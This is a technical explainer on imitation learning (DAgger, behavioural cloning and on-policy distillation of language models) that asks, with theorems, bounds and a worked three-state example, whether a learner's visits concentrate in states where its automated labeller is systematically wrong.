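# Does an imitation learner drift toward the states where its automated labeller is wrong?

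## How a learner is trained on labels for its own states

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill by copying another agent's decisions instead of pursuing a reward. The program learns a policy, which is a function that takes the current situation, or state, and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. Santana notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) that the approach suits tasks where demonstrations are available and trial and error would be unsafe. Researchers have used it to steer cars since the late 1980s.

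In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) used two controllers to drive a one-fifth-scale car around an elliptical dirt track about 30 metres long and 3 metres wide. The first was a planner, which served as the labeller, the automated system that outputs an action for each state it receives. At every control step, fifty times a second, the planner recomputed the best steering and throttle for the next two seconds, using satellite positioning and inertial sensors that together cost more than 6,000 dollars. The second controller was the learner, a neural network that received only a camera image and the wheel speeds, from sensors costing less than 500 dollars. The team wanted the network to drive as well as the planner without the expensive hardware.

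The simplest method is behavioural cloning. The planner drives, a computer records each state with the planner's action, and supervised learning fits the network to the records. The cloned network makes small errors, and each one puts the car slightly off the planner's usual line. The records hold few examples from there, so the network's next action is less reliable and tends to carry the car further off. One of the cloned networks in the experiment crashed into the lower-left boundary of the track, an area the planner's demonstrations had rarely covered.

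What differs between the two drivers is their visited-state distribution, written $d_\pi$ for a policy $\pi$: how often each state occurs when that policy is in control, averaged over the steps of a run. A test run on the dirt track lasted one minute, or 3,000 steps. A policy that spent 30 of those steps close against the lower-left boundary would give that stretch 1% of its visits. Cloning minimises the learner's loss on the labeller's states,

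$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

where $\pi$ is the learner, $\pi^*$ the labeller, and $\ell$ the gap between their actions in state $s$. Once the learner drives alone, the loss that matters is the one on its own states,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

$\pi$ now appears twice, so changing the learner changes both its actions and the states in which those actions are evaluated. Nobody can write down $d_\pi$ for a real car on dirt, so the only way to sample from it is to let the policy drive.

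### DAgger, step by step

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, built an algorithm around that observation and named it Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger. A first learner usually comes from cloning. Each round then goes like this:

1. The current learner drives, and a computer stores every state it reaches.
2. For each stored state, the labeller names the action that it would have taken there. The label need not affect the car, which has already gone wherever the learner took it.
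3. The new pairs of state and label join all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Supervised learning fits a new learner to the whole collection, and that learner drives in the next round.

At the end, Ross and colleagues keep the learner that scores best on validation. They also prove a bound on its loss under the distribution of states it visits.

Step 3, which gives the method its name, also limits how quickly the training data can change. Pan and colleagues started with 3,000 labelled frames of the planner's driving and ran three rounds, each adding about 3,000 more. The last rollout (one run of a policy from start to finish) therefore supplied only about a quarter of the final network's training data, and older states still influenced the learner after it had stopped visiting them.

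DAgger also allows the labeller to share control during step 1. In round $i$ the car follows the mixture

$$\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat{\pi}_i,$$

where $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the current learner. The formula looks like an average of two steering commands, but Santana explains that it describes a switch: at each step the labeller's action goes to the wheels with probability $\beta_i$, and the learner's action goes otherwise. On the dirt track the planner's probability was 60% in the first round, 36% in the second and 21% in the third. Early learners make many mistakes and reach states that later learners will never see, and sharing control keeps some of those out of the data. The price is that the collected states belong to neither policy alone. According to Ross and colleagues, the version in which the labeller drives only in the first round often performs best in practice.

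Practical choices further narrow the states the learner trains on. Pan's team stopped any run that was about to crash and excluded it from the training data. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) work with a much larger driving model in simulation and collect labels only around takeovers, when a planner takes over driving because the learner has had an accident or is close to one. The loop has many current variants. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the labeller is a policy trained by reinforcement learning in an abstract simulator, and the learner works from pixels. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the driver-assistance system openpilot by adding states from its own simulated drives to the training data, some with a target from a map-based teacher and some with no target.

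### The same loop with text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It is a policy if we treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, define the state as the prompt plus the part of the response already written. This state is called the prefix.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, typically larger model, the teacher. If the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, this is again cloning and has the same weakness, because in use the student has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training on the teacher's text to studying a grandmaster's chess games, which show strong moves in positions that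 a novice will rarely reach.

In on-policy distillation, the learner is a student model that writes text, and the labeller is a teacher model that labels it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, arrived at this method by treating distillation as imitation learning with an expert that can be queried. In the fully on-policy form of their algorithm, the student writes a response to each prompt in a batch at every training step. At each position in a response, the teacher takes the prompt and the student's prefix and returns a probability for each possible next token, so each label is a whole distribution instead of a single action. An update then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the standard setup of *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), the teacher stays frozen and receives only the prompt and the prefix. A variant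 also gives it the reference solution.

The update treats the sampled text as fixed. It adjusts what the student would write after each of these prefixes, without accounting for how the adjustment will change the prefixes the student produces next. That change affects training only when the student writes again.

On-policy distillation also usually does without DAgger's aggregated dataset. Agarwal and colleagues sample fresh text at each step and do not store it for later ones, although a setting in their algorithm can mix in examples from a fixed dataset. Each round of acting, labelling and retraining then shrinks to a single update. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained their students for 150 updates, which would be 150 rounds if every update drew new text, compared with three for the car. Some systems do reuse older responses to save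 computation. Song and Zheng point out that rescoring an old response updates the labels, but the states still come from an older version of the learner. The difference from DAgger matters for drift because a shift in the states the learner visits changes the whole batch when rollouts are fresh, but only the newest part of DAgger's training set.

### Forward and reverse KL

Moving one distribution towards another requires a measure of the gap between them. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token and then averages over tokens. The answer depends on whose probabilities weight the average. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher, $\pi_S$ for the student and $v$ running over the possible next tokens,

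$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

Forward KL weights each token by its probability under the teacher. It is large when the student gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, so it pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL weights each token by its probability under the student. It is large when the student favours a token that is improbable under the teacher, so it can also be read as a reward on the student's own choices. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that reverse KL largely ignores good options the student never tries.

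Suppose that at some prefix the teacher gives 49.5% to each of two sensible tokens and 1% to a poor one. Student A puts 98% on one sensible token and 1% on each of the others. Student B puts 30% on each sensible token and 40% on the poor one. With natural logarithms, B is closer to the teacher by forward KL (about 0.46, against 1.59 for A), but A is closer by reverse KL (about 0.63, against 1.18 for B).

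Forward and reverse KL are both sums over next tokens at a given prefix, and neither determines which prefixes come up. This is easy to miss because on-policy training is often paired with reverse KL, and training on the teacher's text with forward KL. Piskorz and colleagues treat the choice of which policy writes the text, which determines the prefixes, as independent of the choice of KL direction, which determines how the models are compared at each prefix.

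### When a label is wrong

Robotics papers tend to call the labeller "the expert", and the 2011 analysis measures the learner's loss against the labeller, so under this convention a label cannot be wrong. To judge whether a label is wrong, we need a separate reference expert, which might be a trusted human, a verified answer or an oracle model.

On the states that the learner visits, the imitation loss measures the gap between learner and labeller, and the labeller error rate, $\eta$, is the share of those states where the labeller's label is wrong according to the reference expert. Either can be low while the other is high. On the dirt track, the imitation loss fell from 0.090 after the first round to 0.075 and then 0.064. The planner's own loss in the same table is zero because the planner is compared with itself, and it would still be zero if the planner behaved dangerously at the lower-left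 boundary.

The second gap can be wide even for a good labeller. Zhong and colleagues used PDM-Lite, a planner that reads the positions of other vehicles and the lane geometry directly from the simulator and completes 92% of routes successfully on a standard driving benchmark. They let a camera-based learner drive until it collided, then went back to the states just before the collision and simulated the planner's plan from each one. The plans led to a predicted collision in 29.6% of states from the last two seconds and 43.2% from the last second, compared with 0.47% of states after the planner had taken control. One reason they give is that the planner follows a fixed route and responds to most threats by braking, which does not help when there is no longer room to stop.

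The team picked these states because a crash came next, so the percentages do not measure $\eta$ over all of the learner's driving. The check is also approximate, because it assumes that other road users do not react. Still, the labeller that was nearly faultless on its own path gave bad labels in places where the learner had taken the car. Song and Zheng warn of the same problem with text, where a capable teacher can mislead the learner after a prefix that contains errors.

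Some labelling errors are random and tend to average out over many labels. A blind spot is a set of states where the labeller is systematically wrong, so asking it again produces the same mistake. Suppose a labeller is always wrong in one blind spot and right everywhere else. If 1% of the learner's visits are to states in the blind spot, $\eta$ is 1%. If retraining raises that share to 5%, $\eta$ rises to 5%, even though the labeller hasn't changed.

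The learner's behaviour determines which states are labelled, and those labels shape the next learner. Drift towards the labeller's errors can involve concentration, where the share of visits that fall in the labeller's blind spots rises as training proceeds, and compounding, where a rise in one round causes a further rise in the next. Shares of 1%, 5%, 5% and 5% over four rounds would show concentration from a single shift that then settled. Shares of 1%, 3%, 8% and 17% would be consistent with compounding but would not prove it, because harder tasks each round could produce the same series. A report also needs to state whether the share is of all visits or only off-track ones. A learner that improves spends less time off track, so blind spots can make up a smaller share of all its visits but a larger share of its off-track visits over the same rounds.

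## Labeller errors and what DAgger's guarantee leaves out

Measuring concentration means counting visits to blind spots, which requires a definition of a blind spot. Suppose a labeller returns action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $p(a\mid s)$, and the reference expert accepts or rejects each action in that state. The state belongs to a blind spot if the expert rejects the labeller's most probable action there.

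The words "most probable" distinguish a blind spot from random noise. Take a state with two possible actions, only one of them acceptable. If the labeller picks the acceptable action 75% of the time, the majority of eleven labels is right 96.6% of the time. If it picks the acceptable action only 25% of the time, the majority is right 3.4% of the time. Taking the majority of repeated labels therefore reduces errors from noise but increases errors at a blind spot. Training has much the same effect, because a learner that sees many conflicting labels for the same state tends towards the most common one.

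Many automated labellers are deterministic. A planner or a frozen teacher model, for example, may give the same label every time it receives the same state, so its errors can average out only across similar states. Suppose a planner wrongly brakes in 25 of 100 nearly identical camera frames and correctly swerves in the other 75. A network that can't tell the frames apart will learn to swerve. If the planner wrongly brakes in 75 of them instead, the network will learn to brake, and all 100 frames form a blind spot. The boundaries of a blind spot therefore depend partly on which states the learner can tell apart.

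Consistent labels can still be wrong, a problem Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) encountered in *Old Experience, New Lessons*. Their robot works on its own most of the time, with occasional human corrections. Once those corrections have improved its policy, the latest version relabels observations from earlier runs. The method accepts a new label only if the versions saved after successive rounds predict nearly the same action. That filter removes erratic labels but not errors that every saved version shares, and imitating an accepted label exactly can reinforce such an error. Li and colleagues therefore train the robot towards a region around each accepted label, assuming only that an optimal action lies somewhere inside it.

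### Errors that resemble a blind spot

A labeller can be uncertain about a state without being wrong there. Its uncertainty is usually measured by the margin, the probability of the most likely label minus that of the runner-up. If a labeller gives 40% to braking, 35% to swerving and 25% to holding course, the margin is 5 points, and it takes many labels to establish which action is most likely. But if braking is acceptable, the state is not in a blind spot. If a labeller gives 95% to a fatal swerve, the margin is at least 90 points, yet the state is in a blind spot.

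Other labels differ from the reference expert's own choice but do no harm. A car can often pass an obstacle on either side, so a planner that always goes left isn't wrong just because a human driver would have gone right. A solution to a mathematics problem can also continue in several sound ways. The definition therefore uses the set of actions the reference expert accepts, because comparing labels with a single recorded human action would count harmless differences as errors and overstate $\eta$.

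A learner can fail to learn from a correct label, and this is the hardest case to recognise from outside. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, asked language models to write the rules of a board game as a program, which a search algorithm then used to choose moves. Under the game's tiebreak rule, the side with more material wins if play reaches the move limit. Aguilar Martín left that rule out of the written description and tried to teach it by example. In the DAgger version, the current program played against itself, the true game labelled each transition, and the new labels were added to the dataset. Over three rounds the number of transitions that revealed the tiebreak rose to 3, then 5, then 11, but the model never wrote the rule into the program.

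The labeller was the game itself, so $\eta$ was zero and the failure was entirely imitation loss. The DAgger run is thin evidence because it used one random seed and 30 test games. Aguilar Martín also found that the test harness had been cutting the expected values out of its error messages, so the model had rarely received the rule's effect in readable form. In twelve further runs, outside the DAgger loop, the repaired messages showed the expected result next to the program's own. All twelve programs still lacked the tiebreak, though nine handled nearly everything else correctly. When the written description included the rule, the model coded it on the first attempt.

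Someone who sees only the learner's play can't distinguish this problem from a blind spot in the labeller, because in both cases the learner keeps failing in one region however many labels it receives. The two problems need different remedies, since better labels would not have helped in the board game and a more capable learner would copy a blind spot more faithfully. Distinguishing them requires checking the labels against the reference expert.

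### What interaction recovers from a noisy labeller

There is a good theory for random errors. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, study a learner that acts for $T$ steps per episode and can ask a noisy expert for a label in any state it reaches. The expert draws each label at random from a distribution that depends on the state. The learner tries to match $\pi^*$, the policy that always takes the expert's most probable action, and its regret is how much less total reward it earns than $\pi^*$ over all episodes.

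Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound for fixed demonstrations shows that interaction matters a great deal in this setting. Their example is a binary tree of depth $T$ in which one leaf has a higher reward than all the others. At every node the expert names the correct branch with probability 3/4. In a recorded demonstration the expert follows its own noisy choices, so it reaches the best leaf with probability $(3/4)^T$. For $T=50$ that is about one demonstration in 1.8 million. Once a demonstration leaves the correct path, its remaining labels give no information about where the best leaf is. Sekhari and colleagues conclude that any method limited to such recordings needs a number of them that grows exponentially with the horizon.

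A learner that can ask questions has a much easier task. It can query the root 61 times, take the majority answer, move down that branch and repeat. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value, each majority is wrong with probability below 0.05%. Fifty levels take about 3,000 labels, and the chance that any of the majorities is wrong is under 3%.

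The general result allows for states where the expert is unsure. Let $n_{m,h}$ be the number of episodes in which $\pi^*$ would meet a state with margin $m$ or less at step $h$, and let $R_h$ measure how hard the expert's label probabilities are to learn at that step. For a finite set of candidate models, $R_h$ is at most about the logarithm of their number. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret over all episodes is at most

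$$\min_{m}\Big\{\,T\sum_{h=1}^{T} n_{m,h}+\frac{T}{m^2}\sum_{h=1}^{T}R_h\Big\}.$$

If every state on the path of $\pi^*$ has a margin above some fixed $m$, the first sum disappears. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total regret then stops growing with the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. However, the second term grows quickly as the margin shrinks. Reducing the margin from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies it by 100.

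The margin condition is weaker than it may look, because it applies only to states that $\pi^*$ itself would visit. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver, who reliably gives clear answers in familiar traffic but not in a rare emergency. Their proof uses the first step where the learner and $\pi^*$ choose different actions. Both have passed through the same states until then, so this step occurs in a state that $\pi^*$ visits. If the margin there is small, the first sum counts that step; if it is large, the learner has misjudged a clear label, and the second sum limits how often that can happen.

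With clean labels, there is less reason to query the labeller on the learner's own states. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a lower bound that also applies to online imitation of a deterministic expert. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, summarise the matching positive result that if the total reward has a fixed cap and the learner can represent the expert exactly, the number of demonstrations cloning needs does not grow with the horizon $T$. But they also model a noisy labeller, which follows a clean expert with probability $1-q$ and otherwise draws from a noise distribution. Once $q$ exceeds roughly $1/T$, cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows like $(1-q)^{-T}$, a factor of about 38,000 for $q=0.1$ and $T=100$. Querying the same labeller on the learner's own states reduces this to a polynomial in $T$.

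If the learner does not know the noise distribution, the guarantee needs a further condition. Let $\rho$ be the largest share of the noise that falls on any one action. The bound of Sriraman and colleagues for a deterministic expert has $(1-q(1+\rho))^2$ in its denominator, so it requires $q(1+\rho)<1$. The correct action has a probability of at least $1-q$ and a wrong one has at most $q\rho$, so this condition ensures that the correct action is the most likely label. Suppose the labeller is wrong 60% of the time, so $q=0.6$. If the noise is spread evenly over ten wrong actions, each gets 6% and the correct action is still the most likely label, at 40%. If all the noise falls on one wrong action, that action becomes the most likely label, at 60%, and the labeller has a blind spot.

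Neither theory covers systematic labeller error. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* rules it out through its condition on unknown noise. Sekhari and colleagues allow it, but their target policy $\pi^*$ takes whichever action the labeller ranks highest, and they note that this policy may not be optimal for the task. If the labeller names the same wrong action three times in four in some state, the margin is 0.5, which is large enough for the learner to acquire that action quickly, with no regret against $\pi^*$. To save labels, their algorithm also requests them only where its own prediction is uncertain, so it would soon stop requesting labels for that state.

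### The theorem behind DAgger

The DAgger guarantee has a similar gap. Ross and colleagues give each action a task cost between 0 and 1 and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's average loss on its own states, using a loss that is at least 1 whenever learner and labeller choose different actions. The last ingredient is $u$, a bound on how costly one deviation can be:

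$$Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,a)-Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*)\le u$$

for every action $a$, every step $t$ and every state the learner can reach at that step. $Q^{\pi^*}_{k}(s,a)$ is the expected cost over $k$ steps of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then leaving the labeller in control. Under these conditions,

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon.$$

The proof uses runs in which the learner drives for the first $t$ steps and the labeller drives the rest. Increasing $t$ from $0$ to $T$ one step at a time turns the labeller's run into the learner's. Each increase changes the cost only if the two disagree at the added step, and then by at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ changes gives the bound $uT\varepsilon$.

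How useful the bound is depends on $u$. With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, a $u$ of 2 adds at most 0.2 to the total cost. If one deviation can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ is about 100 and the bound rises to 10, the same as the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for cloning with equal loss on the labeller's states. Ross and colleagues point out that $u$ stays small when the labeller can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. In their racing game, a kart that falls off the track returns to the centre, which probably limits the damage from one bad turn to about one fall.

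The theorem for DAgger itself adds the training loop. After a number of rounds $N$ of order $uT$, up to logarithmic factors, at least one of the learners satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1),\qquad \varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the loss of the best single policy in hindsight, averaged over the states from every round. The proof requires a bounded, strongly convex loss, and the labeller's share of control must shrink geometrically from round to round. The training procedure must also be no-regret, meaning that the average loss of the successive learners approaches that of the best single policy. The basic version assumes unlimited data in each round.

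These are substantial assumptions. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem's guarantee does not strictly cover most current learners, though it can still serve as a guide. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the bounds depend on the loss achievable at visited states and do not guarantee performance with finite data. Ross and colleagues prove a finite-sample version, but its bound depends on the training loss of the best available policy. If no policy in the learner's class can fit the labels, that loss is large and the bound is of little use.

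Suppose the labeller is wrong in some states. $\varepsilon_N$ measures disagreement with the labeller, so copying a wrong label lowers it. $J(\pi^*)$ measures the true task cost, but only along the labeller's own path. If the labeller is wrong in states on that path, the theorem guarantees only that the learner will be nearly as good as a flawed labeller. Santana notes that even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can degrade performance.

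Labeller errors in states the labeller never reaches when it drives don't change $J(\pi^*)$ and can affect the bound only through $u$. If one wrong turn takes the car somewhere the labeller cannot drive safely, handing control back does not help, and $u$ is large. The planner that Zhong and colleagues tested just before crashes may be an example. The bound still holds there, but it allows a large extra cost. If the task cost were disagreement with the labeller, the bound would hide the problem completely, because $J(\pi^*)$ would be zero by definition and $u$ would be at most 1.

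### Two inequalities that include the reference expert

To bring labeller errors into view, take a deterministic learner $\pi$ and a deterministic labeller $\pi^*$, and count an action as wrong if the reference expert rejects it. Three quantities describe the states the learner visits: its true error $E(\pi)$, which is the share where its own action is wrong; the labeller error rate $\eta(\pi)$; and the imitation loss $\varepsilon(\pi)$, now simply the share where the two actions differ. The first inequality is

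$$|E(\pi)-\eta(\pi)|\le\varepsilon(\pi).$$

If the learner's action is wrong in some state, either the labeller's action is wrong there too or the two actions differ. Averaging over visited states gives $E\le\eta+\varepsilon$. Swapping the learner and labeller in this argument gives $\eta\le E+\varepsilon$.

With $\eta=5\%$ and $\varepsilon=2\%$, the true error lies between 3% and 7%. It is 3% if every disagreement happens where the labeller is wrong and the learner's choice is acceptable, and 7% if every disagreement replaces a correct label with a wrong choice. A perfect imitator's error is exactly $\eta$, so failing to copy the labeller can be an advantage.

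The second inequality limits how far $\eta$ can move when the learner takes control:

$$\eta(\pi)\le\eta(\pi^*)+T\,\varepsilon(\pi),$$

where $\eta(\pi^*)$ is the labeller's error rate on the states it visits when it drives. To prove it, run both policies from the same starting state and give them the same luck, so that any random event in the environment turns out alike for both. This is called coupling. The two runs pass through identical states until the policies first choose different actions. The chance that this happens at some point in $T$ steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is $T\varepsilon$. In all other runs, the labeller errs on exactly the same states whoever is driving. Even if it errs at every step of the runs that separate, they can add no more than $T\varepsilon$ to the average.

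Suppose the labeller is wrong on 1% of the states it visits itself, and a run lasts 100 steps. If the imitation loss is 0.001 per step, $\eta$ under the learner is at most 1% + 10% = 11%. If the loss is 0.01, the bound is 101%, which is uninformative. For a response of 2,000 tokens, the bound exceeds 100% once the loss reaches 0.0005. Bounds based on density ratios, which compare how often two policies visit each state, avoid the factor $T$ but fail where the learner reaches states the labeller never visits.

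A learner's true error can actually get close to the 11%. If one run in ten takes a wrong turn at the first step, and the learner copies the labeller perfectly from then on, the imitation loss is 0.1 disagreements per 100 steps, or 0.001. If the wrong turn leads to a region where the labeller is always wrong, $\eta$ is about 10.8%. By the first inequality, the learner's true error is within 0.1 percentage points of that. An engineer who looked only at the imitation loss would see a learner that matches its labeller 99.9% of the time.

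Language models sample tokens at random, so the argument must replace the share of disagreements with the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions. This distance is the smallest possible probability that two coupled draws differ. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. An average KL of 0.01 per token therefore allows an average distance of up to 7%, and the guarantee no longer limits the drift after about 14 tokens. The actual drift may be far smaller, but a low KL alone does not establish that.

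The learner can therefore drift beyond the labeller's own behaviour only if it imitates imperfectly. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, it visits the same states as the labeller in the same proportions and makes the same mistakes at the same rate. The same limit applies separately in each round, as long as the labeller and the tasks stay the same. With 100-step runs and imitation losses of 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001 in three successive rounds, the ceilings on $\eta$ are 41%, 21% and 11%. The actual rate could still climb from 2% to 5% to 9% under those ceilings, so a falling imitation loss leaves less room for compounding but does not rule it out.

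Few learners get $\varepsilon$ close to zero. Sriraman and colleagues note that a robot often has less sensory input than its demonstrator, and that a small student model may be unable to represent a large teacher's policy. In such cases more labels will not reduce $\varepsilon$ below some minimum, and even a small minimum, multiplied by the length of a long run, leaves considerable room for drift.

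## How visits could concentrate where labels are wrong

The bounds on $\eta$ allow an imperfect learner to spend much of its time in states where the labeller is wrong, but they give no reason to expect it. One possible reason is a selection effect, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. The learner sometimes slips, meaning that it takes an action that carries it off the labeller's usual path.
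2. Where the off-track labels are right, retraining teaches the learner to return.
3. Where the off-track labels are wrong, retraining doesn't teach it to return and may teach it to stay.
4. After retraining, the slips that last are therefore mostly the ones that end in a blind spot.

Retraining stops the learner from visiting off-track states with good labels, but it keeps visiting those with bad labels, even though nothing in this process steers it towards the labeller's errors. The analysis by Ross and colleagues supports steps 1 and 2 because it covers learners that make mistakes and labellers that can recover from them. It can't support steps 3 and 4 because it measures every mistake against the labeller's own choices.

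### Where the argument could fail

Ross and colleagues cite an example of slipping, due to Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If its error rate is 1% when the previous item is correct, it can make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps once it has to rely on its own outputs, because one wrong output spoils the next prediction. But a learner with the labeller's sensors and enough capacity may slip so seldom that the consequences hardly matter. A language model that samples tokens at random will still sometimes pick a poor one, but if its probabilities match the teacher's, it visits blind spots no more often than the teacher does.

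Correct labels don't always bring the learner back, either. In Aguilar Martín's board game, the language models received correct labels but never learned the tiebreak rule. Sometimes there is no way back. A car a metre from a wall at full speed may have no action that the reference expert would accept. The definition then counts the state as a blind spot whatever the labeller outputs, so a better labeller would not help.

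Whether wrong labels keep the learner in place depends on the kind of error. If the labeller's mistake is to accelerate towards the wall, the run ends within a few steps and the next one starts on track, so the learner makes few visits to the states with wrong labels, even though each visit ends in a crash. Visits build up only when the wrong action leaves the learner where it is or moves it between states with the same error, as when a planner waits indefinitely behind a parked car. Even then, if the learner has seen many correct labels in similar states, it may generalise from those instead of copying the error, and drive around the parked car.

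Slips can also last for reasons unrelated to labels, such as a camera view that doesn't show the learner has left the path. The conclusion in step 4 applies only to off-track time, so it can hold even when blind spots take up a smaller share of all visits.

### A chain with three states

A small example with invented numbers shows how much these conditions matter. The learner is in one of three states. In G it is on track and the labels are right. In R it is off track and the labeller correctly outputs "return". In B it is also off track, but the labeller outputs "stay", which the reference expert rejects.

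At each step in G, the learner slips with probability 0.02. Nine slips in ten lead to R and one in ten leads to B. At each step in R or B, it either returns to G, with a probability called the escape rate, or stays where it is. Before the learner has trained on any off-track states, it returns only by luck, and its escape rate is 0.05 from both. After training, it follows the labels, so its escape rate is 0.9 from R and 0.01 from B.

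In the long run, as many steps lead into each state as out of it. If $e_R$ and $e_B$ are the escape rates, this gives

$$\frac{d(R)}{d(G)}=\frac{0.018}{e_R},\qquad \frac{d(B)}{d(G)}=\frac{0.002}{e_B}.$$

Before training, the learner makes 0.36 visits to R and 0.04 visits to B for every visit to G, so B's share of all visits is 0.04/1.40, or 2.9%. After training, it makes 0.02 visits to R and 0.20 to B for every visit to G, and B's share is 0.20/1.22, or 16.4%. The labeller is wrong only in B, so $\eta$ equals B's share. A step in G is as likely to end in B as before, but the average stay in B has grown from 20 steps to 100, while the average stay in R has shrunk from 20 steps to about one.

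The imitation loss counts every departure from the label: slips in G, failures to return from R, and returns from B. The true error differs only in B, where it counts failures to return. The table gives both, along with three variants that each change one number.

| Case | $\eta$ | B's share of off-track visits | Imitation loss | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before off-track training | 2.9% | 10% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
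| After off-track training | 16.4% | 91% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| After, but escape rate from B still 0.05 | 3.8% | 67% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| After, but escape rate from R still 0.05 | 12.8% | 36% | 23.3% | 35.9% |
| After, with slip rate 0.002 | 2.0% | 91% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

Training on off-track states reduces this learner's true error by more than a third, while its imitation loss falls by a factor of 13. About nine-tenths of the remaining true error occurs in B.

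The variants separate two effects that the four-step argument treats as one. If the learner learns to return from R but its behaviour in B doesn't change, B's share of off-track visits still rises from 10% to 67% because visits to R have fallen, but $\eta$ barely changes. Most of the rise in $\eta$ comes from the learner copying "stay" in B, and $\eta$ would reach 12.8% even if the learner learned nothing in R. The strong version of the argument therefore holds only if the labels actively keep the learner in the blind spot, rather than merely failing to help.

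With the slip rate cut to 0.002, B still gets 91% of off-track visits, but $\eta$ ends at 2.0%, below its starting value. Off-track visits have therefore concentrated in B, but visits overall have not.

Run length also affects $\eta$, because 16.4% is a long-run average and runs that start in G approach it slowly. In 100-step runs that all start in G, $\eta$ averages about 6.8% after training, compared with 2.4% before. If the wrong action in B ended the run within two steps on average, and the next run started in G, the long-run $\eta$ would be only 0.4%. A low $\eta$ is therefore possible even if every visit to B ends in a crash.

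### Why a single shift is not compounding

In this example, visits concentrate where labels are wrong, but the concentration doesn't grow after the second round. $\eta$ is 2.9% in the first round and 16.4% in every later one. The learner returns from R and stays in B because of the labels, and later rounds only add more copies of the same labels.

The share of wrong labels in an aggregated DAgger dataset can keep rising after the learner's behaviour has stopped changing, so a rise is not evidence of compounding. In this example, the behaviour stopped changing after the first retraining. Of five equal-sized rounds, the first has 2.9% wrong labels and the other four have 16.4% each, yet the share in the aggregated data rises every round (2.9%, 9.6%, 11.9%, 13.0%, 13.7%). A test for compounding has to use the share of wrong labels among each round's new visits.

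Errors compound only if a higher $\eta$ in one round makes the next learner more likely to enter the blind spot or stay in it. Generalisation could cause this. A learner that can't distinguish states inside the blind spot from those around its edge, where the labels are right, follows the majority label in all of them. If most of these labels are wrong, the learner stays even at the edge, so the next round contains more wrong labels and the blind spot can spread. If most are right, it leaves even from inside the blind spot, so the next round contains fewer wrong labels and the blind spot can become harmless.

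If wrong labels did spread, more slips would end in B. If B's share of slips rose from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 over three rounds, with the escape rates fixed at their values after training, $\eta$ would rise from 16.4% to 28.2% to 37.1%. These rising shares are an assumption, and evidence for them would have to come from checking labels near the edge of a blind spot in each round.

Better imitation elsewhere could also hide the spread. If the slip rate fell from 0.02 to 0.01 and then 0.005 over the same three rounds, $\eta$ would be 16.4%, 16.5% and 13.0%. A slip would be more likely to end in the blind spot with each round, but the overall error rate would still end lower than it began.

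### Loop gain

The simplest description of feedback between rounds is

$$\eta_{\text{next}}=a+g\,\eta,$$

where $a$ is the error rate that would arise without feedback. The number $g$, the loop gain, is how many percentage points the next round's $\eta$ rises for each extra point in this round's. If $g$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, $\eta$ settles at $a/(1-g)$.

If $a=2\%$ and $\eta$ starts at 2%, it stays there when $g=0$. With $g=0.5$, it rises to 3%, 3.5% and 3.75% in the first three rounds and eventually settles at 4%. With $g=0.9$, it approaches 20% but takes 28 rounds to come within one percentage point, so a short experiment would show a steady rise with no sign of levelling off. With $g=1.2$, it rises to 4.4%, 7.3% and 10.7%, and each step is larger than the last. Any positive gain produces compounding in the sense used here, but $\eta$ runs away only if the gain is at least 1.

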